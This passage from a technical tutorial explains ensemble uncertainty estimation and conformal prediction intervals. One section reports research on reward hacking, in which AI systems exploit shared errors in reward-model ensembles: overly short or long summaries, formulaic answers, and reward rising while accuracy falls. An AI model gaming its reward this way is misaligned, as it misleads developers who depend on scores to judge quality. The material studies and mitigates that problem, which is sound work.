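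In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) worked out when prior functions are enough and when bootstrapping also helps. Prior functions create spread among ensemble members even in linear regression, but that spread can disappear too quickly as data accumulate. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore also add random noise to each member's copy of the outcomes, which is similar to the parametric bootstrap.

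The case of a single unknown mean shows why both are useful. Let the prior and the noise each have variance 1, and let there be n readings. Each member draws a random value from the prior and combines it with the readings in the usual Bayesian proportions, so that the random value has weight 1/(n + 1). The members' variance is then

- with the prior draw alone: 1/(n + 1)²
- with noise added to the readings as well: 1/(n + 1), the exact posterior variance.

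With no readings both give 1. With 20 readings the prior draw gives 0.002 and the full method gives 0.048.

An analyst could make up for the shortfall by enlarging the prior functions, but no single scale suits every direction if the data are much more informative in some directions than in others. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error. For example, with 100 observations and two directions whose average signal-to-noise ratios are 1.9 and 0.1, an ensemble's distribution with the right centre is at least 0.79 nats from the true posterior, whatever scale the analyst chooses. Adding noise of the right size to the outcomes removes this error.

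An ensemble that matches the posterior also reproduces its faults when the model is wrong. If the analyst with the mislabelled instrument adds noise with the manual's standard deviation, her ensemble members will disagree too little, as posterior draws do. Resampling the actual readings would avoid this problem.

#### Predicting several outcomes at once

In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, prior functions hardly changed the forecasts of single outcomes but improved joint predictions, which give probabilities to several outcomes together.

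Two forecasters can both give the next coin toss a 50% chance of heads, one because they know the coin is fair and the other because they know it has the same face on both sides but not which face. The first gives two heads in a row a chance of 1/4, and the second gives it 1/2. Joint predictions therefore show whether a forecaster could learn something from the first outcome, which matters for anyone who will act repeatedly.

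Dwaracherla and colleagues found that ensembles with prior functions made better joint predictions than ensembles that used only random restarts, both on simulated classification problems and on CIFAR-10. Once the prior functions were well tuned, bootstrapping by random weights did not improve the predictions further on the original CIFAR-10 data, but it helped when a quarter of the labels in half of the classes were corrupted, which made the data noisier for some inputs than for others. They point out that Nixon and colleagues tested the bootstrap only with small ensembles, on data with little noise, and on single rather than joint predictions.

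They also tested the ensembles on a task with four actions whose average payoffs the program had to learn by trying them. At each step, it picked a member at random and took the action with that member's highest predicted payoff. Differences between the members' predictions lead the program to try uncertain actions, whereas with identical members it repeats the same action until new data change their predictions. Random restarts alone did far worse than prior functions, and prior functions combined with bootstrapping did best.

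At an input with no data, how much the ensemble members disagree depends almost entirely on the scale of the prior functions, which the analyst chooses. Similarly, after ten successes in ten trials, the estimated probability of a failure depends on the prior.

#### Adding plausible new data

Wu and Williamson train each network partly on blends of two training images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, so that the networks make less confident predictions between known examples. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ordinary networks classified 96.8% of the test images correctly, with a log loss of 0.109. Giving blended images as much weight as real ones raised accuracy to 97.8% and cut the log loss to 0.085, but it also widened the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy from 0.8% to 1.7%. Giving them a tenth of that weight reduced the gap to 0.5%, with a smaller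 gain in accuracy. As with prior functions, the result depends on an assumption about cases the data don't include, here that they lie between known ones.

### Reward models that share errors

Some AI developers use disagreement among the networks in an ensemble to decide which outputs to trust. A reward model is a network that scores an AI system's outputs, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The developer then trains the system to earn high scores, or generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods tend to favor outputs whose scores are mistakenly high, and exploiting such errors is called reward hacking.

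An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if its members made different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used artificially generated preference labels and argued that ensembles are effective. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion.

One study trained 25 reward models for each task and network size, five from each of five pretraining runs. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a network learns from general text. The five models from each run differed only in the random seed for the later training on preferences. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but they agreed much less on outputs that a system had optimised for a high score. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward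 models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time.

Ensembles of five reward models did better than single reward models, and they did better still when their members came from different pretraining runs. None of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. All the members of an ensemble gave these outputs high scores, so combining their scores could not help.

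Scores from different reward models are also hard to compare because the models learn only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect training. Two models can give every response a different score and still rank the responses to each prompt identically. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls scores towards zero, to keep such offsets from looking like real disagreement.

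#### How selection magnifies a shared error

The number of candidate responses matters as well as the correlation between errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* bounds the expected amount by which the winning response's average score overstates its quality. With K candidates and a variance of v in the error of the average score, the bound is √(2v log K), plus any offset shared by all responses to the prompt.

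Suppose that K responses are equally good and each judge's error is normal with standard deviation 1. The average overstatement of the winner is then:

| Candidates | One judge | Five judges, errors correlated 0.9 | Five judges, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.11 | 1.45 |

Using five independent judges cuts the overstatement by more than half, though a wider search restores part of it. If the judges' errors are highly correlated, five are hardly better than one.

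Disagreement between the judges gives no warning in this example. With normal errors that have equal variances and correlations, the average score and the spread of the scores are independent, so the judges disagree about the winner no more than about any other response, even when their errors are independent. Subtracting the spread from the average, as Eisenstein and colleagues tried, would not help here. The penalty can help when errors are less regular, for example when one reward model occasionally gives a bad response a very high score and the others do not.

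#### Recent results

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for training. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the quality of the trained system approaches the best achievable level, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. If the errors share a bias, the system approaches the behavior that the biased models reward.

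Models from different developers do not necessarily make independent errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a system on grade-school mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. The system's reward was the average of scores from itself and three fixed models from other developers. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with further training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

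To save compute, developers tend to use ensemble members that are more alike. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, in which several scoring layers share one network or developers average the parameters of several reward models into one. Members that share a network have more errors in common, and a single averaged model leaves no disagreement to measure.

A developer needs an outside measure of quality to find an error that the judges share, but that measure will usually be noisy too. Subtracting it from every judge's score adds the same noise to all the differences, which looks exactly like a shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proposes using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a judge outside the ensemble. The developer computes the judges' errors relative to each measure and takes the covariance between the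 two sets. The noise in the measures then averages out, leaving an estimate of the judges' real errors, including the shared part.

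## Testing and calibrating an ensemble's intervals

An analyst who predicts a number can eventually compare it with the outcome, but her data already contain outcomes that some of the refits did not use. The errors those refits make on these outcomes include the noise and the shared model error that ensemble spread leaves out, so she can use them to set the width of an interval even if her model is wrong.

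### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by ranking errors. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, takes four steps for a 95% interval:

1. Divide the data at random into two parts and fit the model, or the whole ensemble, to the first part.
2. Predict the m outcomes in the second part and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95(m + 1), rounded up.
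4. Add this error to the prediction for a new case, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose m is 19. The position is then also 19, so the analyst takes the largest error. Including the error on the new case, there are 20 errors, and if the cases come in no particular order, each is equally likely to be the largest. The interval misses the outcome only if the new error exceeds the other 19, which happens with probability 1/20.

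The argument does not depend on the model. A bad model makes larger errors, so it gets a wider interval, but the ranks behave the same way. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* gives the general result, which holds at any sample size and requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them, including the new case, is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

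However, the method leaves less data for fitting the model. An analyst with 20 instrument readings would have to hold back 19 to get a 95% interval and could fit the model to only one.

### The jackknife+

Leave-one-out fits let every observation serve both purposes. The jackknife interval takes the prediction of the model fitted to all the data and adds and subtracts a quantile of the leave-one-out errors. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, changed the centre of the interval. For each observation, they take the model fitted without it, predict the outcome at the new input, and then subtract and add the size of that observation's leave-one-out error. For the five numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, this gives:

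| Number left out | Average of the rest | Size of error | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3.25 | 3.75 | −0.5 | 7 |

For a stated coverage of 1 − α (α is 0.05 for a 95% interval) and n observations, the upper end is the upper value in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and the lower end is the lower value in position α(n + 1), rounded down. With five numbers, the stated coverage can be at most 5/6, or 83%, and the interval at that coverage runs from −0.5 to 8.5.

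With 20 instrument readings, the 95% interval runs from the smallest lower value to the largest upper value. When the prediction is a simple average, this interval misses a new reading only if that reading is the furthest of all 21 from their common average. Its coverage is therefore exactly 20/21 (about 95.2%) for any continuous noise distribution. The calculation does not use the manual's standard deviation. With normal noise, the half-width averages about 3.3, compared with 3.2 for the t interval.

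For most problems, the jackknife and the jackknife+ give nearly the same interval, but they differ when removing one observation changes the fit a lot. Barber and colleagues fitted linear regressions to 100 simulated observations and aimed for 90% coverage. When the regressions also had 100 inputs, the jackknife covered about 50% of new outcomes and the jackknife+ covered about 90%.

### Reusing the refits of an ensemble

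Applying the jackknife+ to an ensemble looks expensive, because the analyst would need a new ensemble for each observation she leaves out. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, avoid the extra fits. Each bootstrap sample already leaves out about 37% of the observations, so about 37% of the refits never saw any given one. Statisticians call these refits out-of-bag for that observation. The method works as follows:

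1. Draw B bootstrap samples and fit the model to each.
2. For each observation, average the predictions of its out-of-bag refits at its own input. The distance from this average to the observed outcome is its out-of-bag error.
3. At the new input, average the predictions of the same out-of-bag refits. Subtract and add the out-of-bag error to get a lower and an upper value.
4. Take the ends of the interval from the n lower and n upper values, in the same positions as for the jackknife+.

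For the five numbers, the samples that leave out the 1 are random draws from 3, 4, 5 and 7, so with many refits the average of their means approaches 4.75. The resulting interval is the jackknife+ interval.

With 40 observations and 20 refits for each leave-one-out prediction, the bootstrap version requires about 55 fits, compared with 800 for the direct approach.

An older, simpler method forms the interval by taking the full ensemble's prediction plus or minus a quantile of the out-of-bag errors. It often works, but Kim and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to work for every distribution.

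#### The guarantee and its conditions

Kim and colleagues prove that their interval has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, so a 95% interval covers at least 90% of the time. The result holds for any sample size, any distribution and any model, including a badly wrong one. In practice coverage is usually close to 1 − α. They tested the method on data about crime rates, blog comments and medical care, training on 40 observations at a time. Coverage was near the 90% target for ridge regression, random forests and neural networks, and the intervals were about as wide as those from the direct approach.

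The proof requires that the observations and the new case be exchangeable, that the fitting method ignore the order of the data, and that the analyst draw the number of refits, B, at random. The third condition is needed because all B refits leave out the new case, whereas each observation is missing from a random number of them. To remove this difference, the analyst imagines resampling from all n + 1 cases and sets B to the number of samples that miss the new one. With 100 observations and 270 imagined samples, B would be about 100, usually give or take 16. Kim and colleagues don't expect randomizing B to matter much when the ensemble is large, and they prove a similar guarantee for a fixed B if the averaged prediction is stable.

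#### Why the model can be wrong

Barber and colleagues prove the guarantee for the jackknife+ by counting, and the proof for the bootstrap version follows the same argument. Suppose the analyst has 99 observations and, for the sake of the proof, already knows the new outcome, which makes 100 cases. For each pair of cases, she fits the model to the other 98 and checks which of the two it predicts worse. Barber and colleagues call a case "strange" if the model predicts it worse than the other case in at least 95 of its 99 pairs. The 95% interval can miss the new outcome only if the new case is strange.

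Suppose s of the 100 cases are strange. They have s(s − 1)/2 comparisons with one another, and every comparison has a loser. A strange case loses at most 4 times, so

s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 4s,

which means that s is at most 9. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new one is as likely to be strange as any other, so the probability is at most 9% and coverage is at least 91%. The same count for any n and α gives at least 1 − 2α.

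If the comparisons all fit a single ranking from hardest to easiest to predict, at most 5 cases could be strange and coverage would be at least 95%. The extra 4 are possible because each comparison uses a different fit, so case A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Such cycles are rare when dropping two cases hardly changes the fit, which is why coverage is usually near the stated level.

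Barber and colleagues constructed artificial examples in which coverage falls to about 1 − 2α, so nobody can improve the guarantee without further assumptions. A more cautious version of the interval guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α, but in their experiments it was usually too wide.

### Bootstrap spread compared with conformal intervals

Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, compared conformal intervals with intervals made from bootstrap spread. They used polynomial surrogate models, which are fast approximations to slow computer simulations. These simulations always return the same output for the same input, so there is no noise for the spread to leave out. The only errors are estimation error and model error.

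The ends of their bootstrap interval are quantiles of the refits' predictions, as in the naïve bootstrap. They compared it with the jackknife+ and with full conformal prediction, which tests many candidate values for the new outcome. For each value, the analyst adds the new case to the data, refits the model, and keeps the value if its residual is not unusually large among all the residuals. Full conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α without holding data back, but it requires many more fits.

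In one test, Hatstatt and colleagues used a formula with three inputs in place of a simulation. They fitted a polynomial with about 22 terms to 40 points, checked the intervals on 1,000 new points, and repeated this with 100 training sets. The bootstrap intervals' average coverage was below the stated level, and coverage ranged from very poor to nearly complete depending on the training set. Full conformal intervals reached the stated level on average, and the jackknife+ came close, with slightly wider intervals than necessary. The results were similar for a second formula, with 40 points and a polynomial of about 27 terms.

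The two kinds of interval can differ widely in coverage, as the example of the straight line through the origin shows. Suppose the outcomes follow √x with no noise. With 100 observations, the 95% range of the refitted lines is about 1.2x ± 0.04x. This range contains the curve only near where the line crosses it, which is about 9% of inputs. With 10,000 observations, coverage falls to about 1%. A conformal interval of ±0.21 around the same line covers 95%.

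The coverage of conformal intervals also varies between training sets. Hatstatt and colleagues found that the coverage of full conformal intervals from 40 points varied about as much as that of split conformal intervals would with 40 extra points for calibration. For 90% intervals, that is a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points.

They also show how easily an analyst can lose the coverage guarantee. Their algorithm first chooses which polynomial terms to include. When they chose the terms once, using all the training data, and kept them fixed, full conformal coverage fell well below the stated level and jackknife+ coverage also dropped, because the left-out observations had already influenced the model. Choosing the terms again for each leave-one-out fit restored the coverage. Any tuning of an ensemble likewise has to happen inside each refit.

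Bootstrap spread did better in one respect, because its width had a positive rank correlation with the size of the error and so helped to show where the surrogate was worst. The width of the jackknife+ interval had essentially no correlation with the error, and full conformal intervals were in between.

### Average coverage and local coverage

The conformal guarantee holds on average over inputs. In the noisy version of the curve example, outcomes have mean √x and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With ample data, both split conformal and the jackknife+ give an interval of about 1.2x ± 0.32, which covers 95% of outcomes overall. Its coverage is only 88% at x = 1 and 87% near x = 0.17, but over 99% near x = 0.7, where the line 1.2x crosses √x.

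It is tempting to let the ensemble spread set the shape of the interval. The analyst divides each error by the spread at its input, finds the 95% point of these ratios, and multiplies it by the spread at the new input. Average coverage is still 95%, but for this model the result is much worse. Because the spread is proportional to x, the interval becomes about 1.2x ± 3.3x. A better approach is to divide the inputs into ten equal regions and apply conformal prediction separately in each. The table compares these intervals, with the refits' spread taken from 100 observations:

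| Interval | Average half-width | All inputs | x from 0 to 0.1 | x from 0.1 to 0.3 | x from 0.6 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the refits alone | 0.03 | 12% | under 1% | 1% | 27% |
| Same width everywhere | 0.32 | 95% | 94% | 88% | 99.7% |
| Width proportional to spread | 1.65 | 95% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Separate width in each region | 0.30 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Scaling by spread works better where larger spread goes with larger errors, as it partly did for the river forecasts. This relationship needs to be checked.

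Separate regions need more data, because each region needs at least 19 errors for a 95% interval. The analyst also cannot keep shrinking the regions until each contains a single input. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* points out that no interval of finite length can guarantee its coverage at every input without assumptions about the model and the data.

Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2026), in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, measure each error by how extreme the outcome is under the fitted distribution. If the model is right, this measure has the same distribution at every input in large samples, so one cutoff gives the right coverage everywhere. If the model is wrong, average coverage still holds, but local coverage requires the measure to have a similar distribution across inputs, which they call a restrictive assumption.

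Some attempts to vary the width have no effect. In *Conformalized Polynomial Chaos Expansion for Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Modeling*, Loukrezis and Giovanis (2025) warn that average coverage can hide overconfidence in some regions. They propose dividing the errors by the standard deviation of the outcomes, but they define this as one number for all inputs. The analyst multiplies the cutoff by the same number at the end, so the interval is unchanged. In their first example, they found that the scaling made a negligible difference.

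The guarantee also holds only on average over data sets. *PRESCCO* (2026) notes that a jackknife+ interval built from one particular data set can have arbitrarily low coverage without a further assumption, such as that the fit barely changes when one observation is removed.

### When the data change

All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones. If the instrument's noise standard deviation rose from 1.5 to 2 after the analyst had set her interval, a 95% interval that was correct when she set it would cover only 86% of new readings.

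A change in the inputs alone can reduce a calibrated interval's coverage. In the curve example, suppose the analyst calibrates the interval of ±0.32 on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, but new inputs fall only between 0.1 and 0.3. Coverage drops to 88%, although the curve and the noise are the same. With a correct model, the change in inputs would not reduce coverage. Coverage falls further beyond the range of the data, to about 40% at x = 1.2 and under 1% at x = 1.5.

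*JAWS* (2022) deals with covariate shift, a change in the inputs. The usual remedy is to weight each past error by how much more common its input is among new cases than among old ones. In the example, errors from inputs between 0.1 and 0.3 would get all the weight, and the interval would widen to about ±0.37. The analyst has to know or estimate how the inputs have changed, and weighting can't help at x = 1.5, where she has no errors to weight. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, she needs recent outcomes, which is why Parrella and Wu adjusted their volatility intervals as new errors arrived.

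Repeated observations break exchangeability too. Suppose each case appears twice in the data and the model predicts by copying the outcome of the nearest training input. Leaving out one copy keeps the other in the training data, so every leave-one-out error is zero and the interval has no width. The analyst should leave out both copies together, as with any group of closely related cases.

### Checking an ensemble's intervals

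An analyst can check prediction intervals from any method on outcomes she did not use to fit the model, tune it or set the intervals' width. These test cases should resemble the ones she will predict. For forecasts, that usually means using the most recent data.

1. **Overall coverage.** Count the share of test outcomes inside their intervals. If the true coverage is 95%, chance moves this share by about 1.5 percentage points with 200 test cases and 0.7 with 1,000 (one standard deviation). An interval made from spread alone usually fails here.

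2. **Coverage by input region.** Choose the regions before looking at the results. With 100 cases in a region, chance moves the share by about 2.2 points. Among ten regions with correct coverage, the worst will typically show about 92%, so one such figure means little. In the curve example, the interval of ±0.32 covers 87% of outcomes between 0.1 and 0.2, which is more than three standard deviations too low.

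3. **Coverage by level of spread.** Sort the test cases by ensemble spread and compare coverage in, say, the lowest, middle and highest thirds. This is useful when there are too many inputs to divide into regions. Low coverage where the spread is small suggests errors that the members share, and low coverage where the spread is large suggests that the width should grow with it.

4. **Width.** Compare widths only among intervals that passed the first three checks. An analyst who ignored x entirely could still get 95% coverage with a very wide interval. For the curve, a conformal interval around the best straight line through the origin has a half-width of 0.32, and one around the best parabola has 0.20, close to the 0.196 that the noise alone requires. Hatstatt and colleagues divide the squared width by the variance of the outcomes, so that readers can compare it with the usual relative squared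 error. They also look at how the width varies between inputs and whether it is larger where the errors are larger.

5. **Logarithmic score.** If the ensemble gives a full predictive distribution, average the log loss over the test outcomes. This judges the whole distribution, while coverage judges only two points of it. For the curve, letting the noise variance differ between inputs cuts the straight line's permanent loss only from 0.55 nats to about 0.47, while a parabola cuts it to 0.02. The analyst can't compute these losses without knowing the truth, but the differences between them are the same as the differences between the average scores on her test data.

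If she has no data to spare for testing, the out-of-bag errors can replace the test cases in the second and third checks. The interval's width is set to cover about 95% of these errors, so the overall share covered is not informative, but the shares within each region and each level of spread still are.
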